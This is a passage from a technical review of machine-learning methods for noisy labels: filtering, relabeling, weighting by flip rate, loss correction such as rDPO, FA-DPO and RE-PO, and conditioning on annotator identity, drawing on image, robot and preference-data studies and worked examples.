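Filtering by early loss, like confident learning, can flag hard examples as mislabeled. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* that a strict limit on the loss removes many hard but correctly labeled examples, while a lenient one lets in many wrong labels. They suggest also checking whether the network's confidence in the recorded label is rising relative to every other class. If it is, the label is probably correct even if its loss is still high.

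Wrong labels with low losses may be a more serious problem. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) added 4,000 mislabeled images to a clean training set. Accuracy fell further when the added images were ones whose wrong labels the network learned early than when they were ones it learned late. According to Yuan and colleagues, the network represents the early-learned images as more similar to the wrong class than to their true one from the start of training, as might happen with a dog that looks like a wolf and is labeled "wolf". A filter based on early loss tends to keep these images, so the wrong labels that remain may do damage out of proportion to their number.

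A more basic objection is that memorising wrong labels does not always do harm. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 photographs of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". As the smaller or shallower networks memorised the cars, they eventually became worse at telling new cats from new dogs. The larger, deeper networks performed best after they had memorised every car's label, and stopping early brought no visible benefit. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

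Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also show mathematically, for a simpler kind of model, that training until the model fits every label can give a lower test error than stopping at any earlier point. This requires a particular balance between the part of the model that learns the general rule and the part that fits the exceptions.

These results weaken the argument from memorisation, but filtering may still help. The experiments compared stopping times and did not compare training with and without the random labels. The large networks might have done better still without them. The errors were also random, and systematic errors are more dangerous because a network can learn them early as part of the general pattern.

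### A test on aerial and satellite images

Kröber and colleagues tested three filters on two collections of aerial and satellite images of different types of land use. The first keeps images that form dense clusters with others of the same label in the network's internal representation. The second removes images if the network gave their recorded class a low average score during training. It closely resembles the most reliable detector in Pickler and colleagues' comparison. The third is confident learning. Kröber and colleagues made 10% to 70% of the training labels wrong and compared networks trained with and without filtering.

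| Wrong labels | Average gain in accuracy from filtering |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 points |
| 30% | 11.2 points |
| 50% | 15.5 points |
| 70% | 4.1 points |

At 10% noise, the wrong labels reduced accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, and the filters recovered most of that loss. At 70%, they failed in two ways. The first two filters sometimes overestimated the noise so badly that they left less than a tenth of the data, which was too little to learn from. And when the errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes, the filters could not separate correct labels from wrong ones well enough to lower the noise rate, and accuracy usually fell.

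It would have been hard to know in advance which filter to use. The clustering filter gave the highest accuracy in 11 of the 24 combinations of dataset, noise type and noise level, and the lowest in 9. Confident learning almost always found the smallest share of the wrong labels, but it did better than the others when noise was very high.

The conditions were fairly favourable to filtering. Both collections were balanced, easy to classify and almost free of errors before any were added, and the chance of an added error depended only on an image's class. Kröber and colleagues expect real collections to be harder. Larson and Leach's hand check of scanned documents supports this, since confident learning missed most of the bad labels there.

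### Filtering preference pairs

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled test of label errors in preference data. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label pairs of summaries and chat responses. After adding errors to the labels, they trained a small language model on the pairs with DPO. They measured the win rate, which was the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above that of the same model before DPO.

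When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Gao and colleagues estimate the noise in real preference data at 20% to 40%, so most datasets should fall below the range where the win rate drops fastest. Training improved the model even when 45% of the labels were wrong.

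They then removed every pair on which the reward model's confidence in the better response was below a threshold. Confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability, so a threshold of 80% requires the better response's reward to be about 1.4 higher. This removed more than half of the pairs but consistently improved the results when the errors were concentrated among close calls, as they are when annotators choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

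The filter did not help when every pair's label was equally likely to be flipped. Close calls were then no more likely to be wrong than other pairs, so removing them left the noise rate unchanged. A threshold of 99% made results worse for all types of noise because too little data remained. The test also favored filtering, because the confidence scores came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels and judged the results, and no developer has such a model for real human preferences.

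*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) is a newer and broader test, covering 13 cleaning methods and four existing preference datasets. The most consistent method runs six publicly available reward models on each pair and removes the pair if more than half of them score the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Yeh and Li trained Meta's Llama 3 8B with DPO separately on the original and the cleaned data, then scored its responses with a seventh reward model. Cleaning raised the average score from 6.0 to 7.3 on Anthropic's HH dataset and from 6.3 to 8.5 on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with smaller gains on the other two.

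They repeated the comparison with seven other methods of preference training. Across all eight methods, including DPO, the filter raised the average score in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset and method. This is good evidence that developers can clean a dataset without knowing exactly how they will train on it.

Other filters were less reliable. Removing the pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label lowered the average score on HelpSteer2 from 6.5 to 5.7. The gains from the six-model vote may also be overstated, because the model that scored the results may share the biases of the models that voted. With GPT-4o as a second judge, the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 65% to 77% of comparisons. Nobody knows which labels in the four datasets are wrong, so the study could not measure how many errors the filter caught, or how many of the removed pairs recorded a genuine minority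 preference.

### How much to remove

Removing more examples usually leaves fewer errors but also less data. Han and colleagues showed this on images of handwritten digits with 45% of the labels wrong. Co-teaching reached 87.6% accuracy when it set aside 45% of each batch, 97.9% when it set aside 56%, and only 69.5% when it set aside 68%. The best share, 56%, was above the noise rate, probably because some wrong labels have low losses and a stricter filter catches more of them. Digits are also easy to learn, so the networks could still learn them after losing many correct examples.

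Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, describe the trade-off with an upper limit on the error. Suppose that a fraction ε of n labels is wrong. A filter removes a fraction p of the data, and a share t of what it removes is wrong. Until the wrong labels run out, the limit is

A(ε − tp)/(1 − p) + B/√(n(1 − p)),

where A reflects how sensitive the learner is to wrong labels and B how much data it needs. The first term depends on the noise rate after filtering and the second on the number of examples left.

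With 10,000 examples, ε = 30%, t = 90%, A = 1 and B = 10, the limit without filtering is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Removing a quarter of the data lowers the noise rate to 10% and the limit to about 0.22. Removing a third eliminates the wrong labels and lowers the limit to 0.12. Further filtering removes only correctly labelled examples, and the limit is back up to 0.22 once 80% of the data is gone. If t is no higher than ε, the filter does no better than deleting examples at random, as happened with Gao and colleagues' evenly spread flips.

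In practice t changes as the filter removes more examples. The most suspicious examples go first, and a growing share of those removed later are correct but difficult. Minchev and colleagues made 30% of the labels in CIFAR-10 wrong, then removed the quarter of the examples with the highest losses. This removed more than three-quarters of the wrong labels and reduced the noise rate to below 10%.

Developers rarely know A, B or t, but they can try several thresholds and compare the resulting models on a trusted set, a small collection of carefully checked examples. One of the filters that Kröber and colleagues tested, which uses average scores over training, sets its own threshold. Before training, it assigns some examples to a made-up extra class. These labels are certainly wrong, so their scores show how low a wrongly labeled example typically scores, and the filter removes other examples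 that score as low.

The best threshold also depends on the model. Minchev and colleagues compared a single filter for eight image classifiers with a separate filter for each. The shared filter caused an average relative increase in error rates of about 2%, for example from 33% to 33.7%. That increase is small enough to justify cleaning a public dataset only once.

For preference data, Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of the pairs, but their results are uneven. One of their filters uses the method of Wang and colleagues, in which several reward models trained on the same dataset rate each pair. On the UltraFeedback dataset, removing 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs with this filter lowered the average score, and the drop grew as more pairs were removed.

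Changing the threshold cannot help if the score measures the wrong thing. *LESSER* (2026) reports a test with 512 mathematics problems, each with 64 answers from a language model. For half of the problems, coin flips decided which answers were marked correct. One selection rule preferred problems that the model appeared to solve about half the time, since these should be neither too easy nor too hard. Coin flips give every problem a success rate of about one half, so 111 of the 128 problems the rule selected had coin-flip marks. Random selection would have picked about 64 such problems.

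### Removing or repairing

Filtering discards the whole example, even if only its label is wrong. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) compared removal with relabeling in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, using demonstrations that pair a recording of a robot's movements with an instruction. They gave 30% of the demonstrations the wrong instruction, such as "place" for a recording of the robot picking something up, though the movements were still worth learning from.

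Their detector compares each demonstration's camera images and joint positions with those of other demonstrations to infer which task the robot was performing. If the inferred task differs from the instruction, the developer can delete the demonstration or replace the instruction. The researchers cleaned the data with either their own detector or confident learning, then used it to train robots to focus on an object, move to it, pick it up and place it.

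| Treatment of suspect demonstrations | Success on all four tasks | Success at placing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 50% |
| Removal, confident learning | 67.5% | 60% |
| Removal, new detector | 78.8% | 40% |
| Relabeling, confident learning | 85.0% | 40% |
| Relabeling, new detector | 90.0% | 65% |

Holk and colleagues suggest that removing data with the new detector hurt placing because it discarded useful examples of the movement. This is plausible, but each placing figure comes from 20 attempts, so the drop from 50% to 40% is two more failures. The overall gain from removal is also small, from 59 successes in 80 attempts to 63. Relabeling with the new detector produced 72 successes, which is stronger evidence of an improvement.

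In simulation, the effect of filtering depended on how much the robot needed the instruction. Filtering with the new detector raised the success rate from 58.7% to 77.5% on one group of tasks, but lowered it from 86.2% to 83.2% on another, where the researchers think the robot could infer the task from the scene. Filtering with a different detector lowered the success rate on a third group from 51% to 17%.

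Yeh and Li found the opposite for preference pairs, where removal generally worked better than reversing the label. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the six-model vote rejected raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, but reversing them lowered it to 3.2. In a sample of rejected pairs that they read from HelpSteer2, many had vague prompts or lacked the information needed for a good answer. Reversing the label doesn't fix these problems, and it creates an error wherever the original label was right. If 600 of 1,000 rejected labels are wrong, reversing all 1,000 corrects 600 but makes the other 400 wrong, whereas removal leaves no wrong labels in that group.

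Repairing a label makes sense when the rest of the example is worth keeping and the new label is very likely to be right. In a second robot experiment, Holk and colleagues' detector proposed the correct instruction for 98% of the mismatches it caught, and relabeling raised the success rate from 62.5% without cleaning to 77.5%. Confident learning proposed the correct instruction for only 67% of the mismatches it caught, and relabeling with it lowered the success rate slightly, to 60%.

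## The case for weighting

Filtering treats every label as either sound or worthless, but most doubtful labels are somewhere in between. An annotator who is right 65% of the time makes many mistakes, but thousands of such labels together still carry a lot of information. Weighting can use that information. Each label should count according to how much information it carries, which depends on how often labels like it are right. For labels with two possible values, a short calculation gives the weight.

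### What a doubtful label is worth

Suppose a developer wants to learn from preference pairs whether people prefer the shorter of two answers that are otherwise about equally good. Each label is +1 if the annotator chose the shorter answer and −1 if the annotator chose the longer one. If people prefer the shorter answer 52% of the time, correct labels average s = 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. This signal is weak, so a single label provides almost no information and only the total of many labels is useful.

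Now suppose each label has a flip rate of ρ. The average shrinks from s to (1 − ρ)s − ρs = (1 − 2ρ)s. The standard deviation stays at about 1, because every label is still +1 or −1.

The developer multiplies each label by a weight wᵢ and adds them up. The total has an expected value of s Σ wᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ) and a standard deviation of √(Σ wᵢ²). The larger the first is relative to the second, the more likely the total is to have the right sign. The square of their ratio is

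s² × [Σ wᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ)]² / Σ wᵢ².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when wᵢ is proportional to 1 − 2ρᵢ, where it equals s² Σ (1 − 2ρᵢ)². So n labels with a flip rate of ρ are worth n(1 − 2ρ)² perfect labels. The best weight is 1 for a label that is always right and 0 for one that is right half the time. It is negative for a source that is usually wrong, since its labels are evidence for the opposite answer.

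If a dataset has 1,000 labels from experts who are right 95% of the time and 9,000 from crowd workers who are right 65% of the time, the best weights are 0.9 for the experts and 0.3 for the crowd. With these weights, the experts' labels are worth 1,000 × 0.81 = 810 perfect labels and the crowd's are worth 9,000 × 0.09 = 810, for a total of 1,620. With equal weights, the whole set is worth only (1,000 × 0.9 + 9,000 × 0.3)²/10,000 = 1,296. The table also shows the results for crowd workers who are right only 55% of the time. The figures in brackets are the chances that the total has the right sign in the example about answer length.

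| Labels used | Crowd 65% accurate | Crowd 55% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 810 (87%) | 810 (87%) |
| All, equal weights | 1,296 (93%) | 324 (76%) |
| All, best weights | 1,620 (95%) | 900 (88%) |

A filter that keeps only the experts throws away half of the information in the first case and a tenth in the second. In the second case, it does far better than equal weighting, which lets 9,000 nearly random labels swamp 1,000 good ones. Adding the crowd's labels at equal weight helps only if the crowd is right more than about 61% of the time. The best weights always do at least as well as the filter, because a filter is a choice of weights, but the difference hardly matters when the poor labels are close to random.

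The same arithmetic helps decide which labels to buy. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) compared the worth of clean and corrupted data for this purpose. An expert's label here is worth 0.81 of a perfect one, and a crowd worker's, at 65% accuracy, is worth 0.09. The experts are the better buy if they charge less than nine times as much per label.

Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, reach a matching result for a broad family of classifiers. They derive an upper limit on the error of a classifier that learns from several sources with known flip rates. When errors are equally common in both directions, the limit is lowest if each source's total weight is proportional to n(1 − 2ρ)², where n is its number of labels and ρ is its flip rate. Lopsided errors reduce a label's value more. By the paper's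 measure, a label from a source that flips 15% of each class is worth 0.49 of a perfect one, while a label from a source that flips 30% of one class and none of the other is worth 0.29.

The weight 1 − 2ρ also appears when a developer combines several people's labels for the same item. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, weight each annotator's vote by twice their accuracy minus 1, which equals 1 − 2ρ. Their method alternates between combining the votes and re-estimating each annotator's accuracy. In their tests, it was at least as accurate as the best existing methods and about a hundred times faster.

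If each annotator's error rate ρ is known and the errors are independent, the best weight for a vote is log[(1 − ρ)/ρ]. This is 2.94 for the expert and 0.62 for the crowd worker, so one expert outvotes four crowd workers but not five. Under the simpler rule, an expert's vote equals three crowd workers' votes. The two rules agree closely for annotators only slightly better than chance.

### Why shared bias defeats the calculation

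The calculation assumes that the developer knows the flip rates and that the errors are independent, but moderate mistakes about the rates do little harm. If the developer thinks the crowd is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, the data is worth 1,588 perfect labels, compared with 1,620 if the developer used the correct rate.

A shared bias is much more damaging. Suppose the crowd workers slightly prefer long answers. They mislabel 37% of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better and 33% of the pairs in which the longer one is. Their accuracy is still 65%, but they now choose the shorter answer only 48.6% of the time, although it is better in 52% of pairs. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the experts add 32 to the total and the crowd subtracts 76. The total is about −43, with a standard deviation of 40, so the developer reaches the wrong conclusion 86% of the time. With ten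 times as many labels from both sources, the wrong conclusion would be almost certain.

Weights based on accuracy cannot solve this problem. Random errors average out as the data grows, but the bias remains in the total as long as the crowd's labels have any positive weight. In this example, the experts' labels would outweigh the crowd's on average if the crowd's weight were below 0.13, but the developer could not calculate that threshold from an accuracy of 65%. If the experts had the same bias as the crowd, no weights would help.

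### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

A developer who knows how often each kind of error occurs can do better than weighting by overall accuracy. In the biased example, the crowd's share of votes for the shorter answer is 0.33 plus 0.30 times the true share. Subtracting 0.33 from 0.486 and dividing by 0.30 gives the true share, 0.52.

Loss correction applies the same idea during training. Scott and Zhang use a version from earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues. When both kinds of error have the same rate ρ, it replaces the loss on each example with

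[(1 − ρ) × (loss on the recorded label) − ρ × (loss on the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ρ).

For example, suppose the flip rate is 20% and a reward model scores the truly better response 2 points above the other. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the record is correct and 2.13 if it is flipped. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 2.13)/0.6 = −0.54 for a correct record and (0.8 × 2.13 − 0.2 × 0.13)/0.6 = 2.79 for a flipped one. The average corrected loss is therefore 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, exactly what clean labels would give.

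Weighting is still useful after correction. Dividing by 1 − 2ρ amplifies the effect of every label, especially the least reliable ones. At a flip rate of 49%, it multiplies a label's effect by 50. Scott and Zhang consider ten sources of equal size, nine with a flip rate of 1% and one with a flip rate of 49%. If the corrected losses of all ten count equally, the upper bound on the error is about 15 times as high as with the best weights. Those weights more than cancel the amplification, and a label's net influence is again proportional to 1 − 2ρ.

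The corrected loss also has no lower limit. At a 20% flip rate, a model that gives the recorded choice a lead of 20 has a corrected loss of about −6.7, and a larger lead lowers it further. A large network can therefore keep reducing its training loss by becoming more certain of every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

Another form of correction avoids this by adjusting the model's prediction. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p of being the better one, and labels are flipped at rate ρ, then the probability of that choice being recorded is (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p). The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it can never fall below zero. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply this loss to DPO with a separate flip rate for each pair, and call the method FA-DPO. They estimate the rates from the lengths of the two responses, their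 predictability under the language model and the gap between the scores it gives them. The method alternates between estimating the rates and training the model. If the rates are right, the best model under this loss is the same as the best model under clean labels.

The table compares four losses at a flip rate of 20%, for three values of p. Each number measures how strongly one pair pushes the model towards the recorded choice.

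| Loss | p = 12% | p = 50% | p = 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO (label smoothing) | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| rDPO (corrected loss) | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| FA-DPO (corrected prediction) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Label smoothing treats each record as 80% one way and 20% the other, so it pushes the model back once p exceeds 80%. The corrected loss adds the same amount to every push. Only FA-DPO greatly reduces the influence of records to which the model assigns a low probability, which are the most likely to be wrong. When p is 50%, FA-DPO multiplies the ordinary push by 1 − 2ρ, the weight derived above for a weak signal. At a flip rate of 50% the push is zero, and above that it reverses.

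### Estimating reliability during preference training

Developers seldom know the flip rates in advance. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate them while the language model is training. Their method resembles the Dawid–Skene procedure, with the model's own predictions in place of other annotators' votes:

1. Start by assuming that every annotator is right 90% of the time.
2. For each pair, take the model's current probability p that the recorded choice is the better one and the annotator's estimated reliability η. The confidence in the label is c = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
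3. Train the model as if a share c of the label pointed the recorded way and the rest pointed the other way.
4. After each batch, move each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average confidence in their labels, then return to step 2.

At first the model's probabilities are close to 50%, so the confidence in each label is about 90%. Once the model gives a recorded choice a 12% chance of being better, the confidence in that label drops to 55%. At a 5% chance, it drops to 32%.

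Under Cao and colleagues' formulas, a doubtful label loses most of its influence but still counts slightly in favour of the recorded choice. They write that a very low confidence reverses the direction of training, but with DPO the push towards the recorded choice equals c − p, which is positive whenever η is above 50%. This is the same push as in FA-DPO with a flip rate of 1 − η.

The main test used preference pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. Cao and colleagues measured results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The win rates below are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

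| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| DPO with corrected loss (rDPO) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

RE-PO also raised this win rate for three other preference-training methods on both models, although label smoothing did better in two of the eight combinations of method and model. But starting Mistral's reliability estimate at 99%, 75% or 55% instead of 90% lowered the win rate to about 31%, eliminating more than half of the seven-point gain.

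These pairs have no annotator identities, so the researchers treated them all as the work of one annotator. In a second test, on MultiPref, they estimated a reliability for each annotator. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. They did not test a single shared reliability on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from estimating reliability separately for each annotator.

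In a controlled test with artificial errors, RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true reliabilities. However, the method relies on the model's judgement of which labels are doubtful. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. Likewise, a model that already favours long answers would rate annotators with the same preference as more reliable.

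Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, runs the Dawid–Skene procedure before training and replaces the recorded preferences with the inferred ones. It removes pairs inferred to be ties and weights the rest by how strongly the annotators agree, counting reliable annotators more. Agreement is a = 1 − H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the reliability-weighted split of votes between the two responses. In their main test, each pair's weight is ½[tanh(a) + 1].

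Under this rule, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators has 0.51, and an even split has 0.50. A heavily disputed pair therefore keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested the two parts of RGPO separately by training Llama 3 8B on MultiPref with DPO. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, again adjusting for length, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

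| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the inferred preferences, and the weights added about one point. Part of inferring the preferences is filtering, because RGPO classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally. A simpler filter, which removed the pairs whose annotators were least confident, reached 36.1% and 45.2%. Across two datasets, two language models and three methods of preference training, the full RGPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate every time, by 0.1 to 11.7 points.

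Weights can also apply to parts of a response. A rejected answer may contain several correct steps before its one mistake, so *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of individual tokens (words or word fragments) instead of whole pairs. In its theory, the best weight for a token is proportional to exp(−λη‖g‖), where η is the flip rate and ‖g‖ measures how strongly that token would change the model. When λ is near zero, all tokens count almost equally, and as λ grows, the method turns into a strict filter. The flip rates are unknown and calculating every ‖g‖ would take too much computation, so in practice the method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the two responses.

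### Learning the weights from a trusted set

All of these methods first estimate how reliable a label is and then turn the estimate into a weight. A developer with a set of trusted examples can skip the estimate and look for the weights that produce the model that performs best on them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models.

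Their method depends on metagradients. A metagradient measures how much the final loss on the trusted set would change if one training example had a slightly higher weight. For a single step of training, it is easy to interpret. If a training pair and the trusted set would change the model's parameters in similar directions, a higher weight on that pair lowers the trusted loss. If they would change them in opposite directions, a higher weight raises it. Driss and colleagues calculate the effect through many steps at a time:

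1. Give every training pair a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model with these weights on a segment of the data, typically a tenth of a full pass.
3. Measure the loss on the trusted set and calculate the metagradient for each training pair through all the steps of that segment.
4. Raise the weights of the pairs that lower the trusted loss and reduce the weights of those that raise it, with a minimum of zero. In the main comparison, each update changes a weight by 0.1.
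5. Train on the next segment with the new weights. After a full pass, reset the reward model to its starting point but keep the weights. Repeat for several passes.

In the main comparison, the training data was 155,577 votes by users of Arena, a service where people compare chatbots' answers. The trusted set had 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and programming, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking whether the mathematics was correct. The test set was another 6,796 pairs of the same kind.

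The learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best selection method, and 0.693 for random guessing. TRAK scores each example by its estimated effect on the trusted loss and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, in this case 90% of the data. The reward model typically gave the recorded choice a 56% probability with weighting and 54% with TRAK.

Weighting also had the lowest loss on the three other training sets in the comparison, by 0.025 to 0.033. When TRAK selected more strictly, keeping only a tenth of the votes, its loss was 1.023, which is worse than guessing. All seven researchers list either Arena, which supplied the votes, or Hiddenweights as an affiliation. Three also list UCLA, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon.

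The learned weights reflect relevance as well as reliability. Arena's users ask about many subjects, and a correct vote on a poem may get a low weight because it does not help with mathematics. In a test that is more informative about poor labels, the researchers mixed in 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or malicious users. Their weights fell as the method ran, and in almost all mixtures the reward model recovered the performance it had lost.

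In the other, they combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which had matched the human choice on 68% of pairs. The mixture did no better than the human votes alone with equal weights, but it did better than either source alone with learned weights. As in the 1,000/9,000 example, the poorer labels add most when they are given less weight.

In theory, a trusted set can correct even systematic error. Driss and colleagues analyse a simplified problem in which half of the labels are correct and the rest share a small bias. More data of the same kind does not remove the bias, and training on everything before fine-tuning on the trusted set leaves some of it in the model. Given enough data, the bias is removed by searching for the training examples that give the best result on the trusted set. The proof assumes a perfect search over all possible subsets,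 which no practical method can do. The trusted labels must also be free of the bias.

Good labels are scarce, so a developer may hesitate to set them aside for tuning weights. In a further test, Driss and colleagues used 250 of the trusted pairs to tune the weights and added the rest to the training data. For every number of trusted pairs they tried, this worked better than adding them all to the training data.

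In some runs with the larger training sets, the weights overfit the trusted examples, and the test loss rose after a few updates. The repeated passes also take a lot of compute. To get more use from that computation, the researchers trained a small formula that predicts a pair's weight from its text. They learned the weights with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and used them to train models of up to 7 billion. The larger models still did better than with equal weights, even when the training data included votes that had not been used to learn the formula.

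### Learning the weights without a trusted set

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, try to learn weights for DPO without trusted labels. A small network sets the weight of each pair from the sum and the difference of the two responses' scores. To tune this network, they translate prompts into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. They favour weights that lead the language model to make the same choice for both versions of a prompt. The tuning uses only prompts on which the model is at least 60% confident.

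They randomly flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in two datasets, one of Reddit post summaries and one of conversations from Anthropic's HH data. They trained Llama 2 7B for one pass and had GPT-5.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO.

| Labels flipped | Wins, summaries | Wins, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 65% |
| 30% | 61% | 74% |
| 40% | 61% | 41% |

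The new model's 41% win rate is still a net gain, because it lost only 17% of comparisons and many were ties. Qu and colleagues also tuned the same weighting network on clean labels. The version tuned without clean labels won clearly more often at 20% noise, and the two versions were within two points of each other at 30% and 40%. They suggest that the clean set may not have represented the data well enough.

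In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the corrected loss, rDPO, also beat plain DPO in all six conditions, with a win rate 22 to 41 percentage points above its loss rate. But it did worse than plain DPO in Cao and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that Qu and colleagues' artificial errors all had the same flip rate, as the correction assumes, while the error rate in ordinary preference data varies.

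The learned weights separated correct labels from flipped ones less well as the noise increased. On the summaries, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33 when 20% of the labels were flipped. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On the conversations at 40%, they were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two.

Random flips are also the easiest errors for this approach to handle. A model that always picks the longer answer will make the same choice after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back, so the consistency test cannot detect that bias.

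### Whether weights still matter in large networks

The most serious objection to weighting is that its effect can fade during training when a network is large enough to fit every training example. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) demonstrated this. Weights matter in a small model because it cannot fit every example, and the weights determine which ones it gets wrong. This trade-off disappears when a model can fit them all.

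Label weights can have less effect on a classifier as training continues. Let m be the lead that the network gives to the recorded class. When m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives we^(−m), or e^(−(m − log w)), which is the same as reducing the lead by log w. A weight of 256 reduces the lead by about 5.5. This matters a great deal if the typical lead is 5, but once the network has fitted every label, training can always lower the loss by making all of the leads larger. If they reach 100, a reduction of 5.5 makes little difference. In the simplest linear models, training converges on the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, whatever the label weights.

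Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with weights that favoured one class over the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of the test images on average, about as much as networks with the same weighting but different random starting points. The effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the work and reached the same conclusion. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

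This supports the argument for filtering that a network can eventually memorise a wrong label even if its weight is low.

Developers can stop training before the effect of the weights fades. When Byrd and Lipton used weights to adapt a classifier to a different mix of classes, the weights improved its accuracy early on, and the benefit disappeared only with further training. The developer then has to choose the stopping point carefully, because it determines how much the weights affect the final model.

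Regularisation also helps. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, stops the leads from growing indefinitely. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. But the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights. Byrd and Lipton ask how a developer should choose a penalty that makes a weight of 3 count as 3. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same dependence but offers no general rule.

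Label smoothing avoids the problem in a different way. If a photograph is labelled 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", the loss on it is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 80%, however long it trains. Weights also keep their effect when the same input appears with conflicting labels, such as when five annotators disagree about a preference pair, because no network can fit all the labels.

The objection is weakest when training makes only one pass through the data, as preference training often does, because the network then has little opportunity to memorise individual labels. Driss and colleagues trained each reward model for a single pass, Qu and colleagues did the same with their language models, and weights improved the results in both studies. An image classifier that makes hundreds of passes through a few thousand photographs is much closer to Byrd and Lipton's experiment, and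 in that case deleting the worst labels is safer than giving them small weights.

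## The case for conditioning

Filtering deletes wrong labels so that the network can't memorise them, whereas conditioning keeps every label and gives the network another way to fit the wrong ones. If the training data includes who produced each label, the network can learn that one annotator answers at random or that another favours long responses, and account for their mistakes without changing what it learns about the input.

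Conditioning can also work when a bias makes weighting fail. In the earlier example, 9,000 labels from crowd workers who leaned towards long answers outweighed 1,000 from experts, although people preferred the shorter answer in 52% of pairs. The experts chose the shorter answer in about 51.8% of pairs and the crowd in 48.6%. A model that receives the source of each label can learn the two rates separately, and a developer who asks it for the experts' rate has an 87% chance of correctly concluding that people prefer the shorter answer more often. Deleting the crowd's labels would work equally well in this example, but in a real dataset those labels would also help the model learn to read prompts and responses.

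However, the developer has to condition on the right source. Averaging the two rates in the proportions of the dataset gives 0.1 × 51.8% + 0.9 × 48.6% = 48.9%, and the bias returns. Averaging over annotators when the model is used can therefore limit the damage from random errors, but not from a bias that most annotators share. Conditioning on a trusted source or a high level of quality can avoid such a bias, as long as the trusted examples are free of it.

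### TRAM and the random annotator

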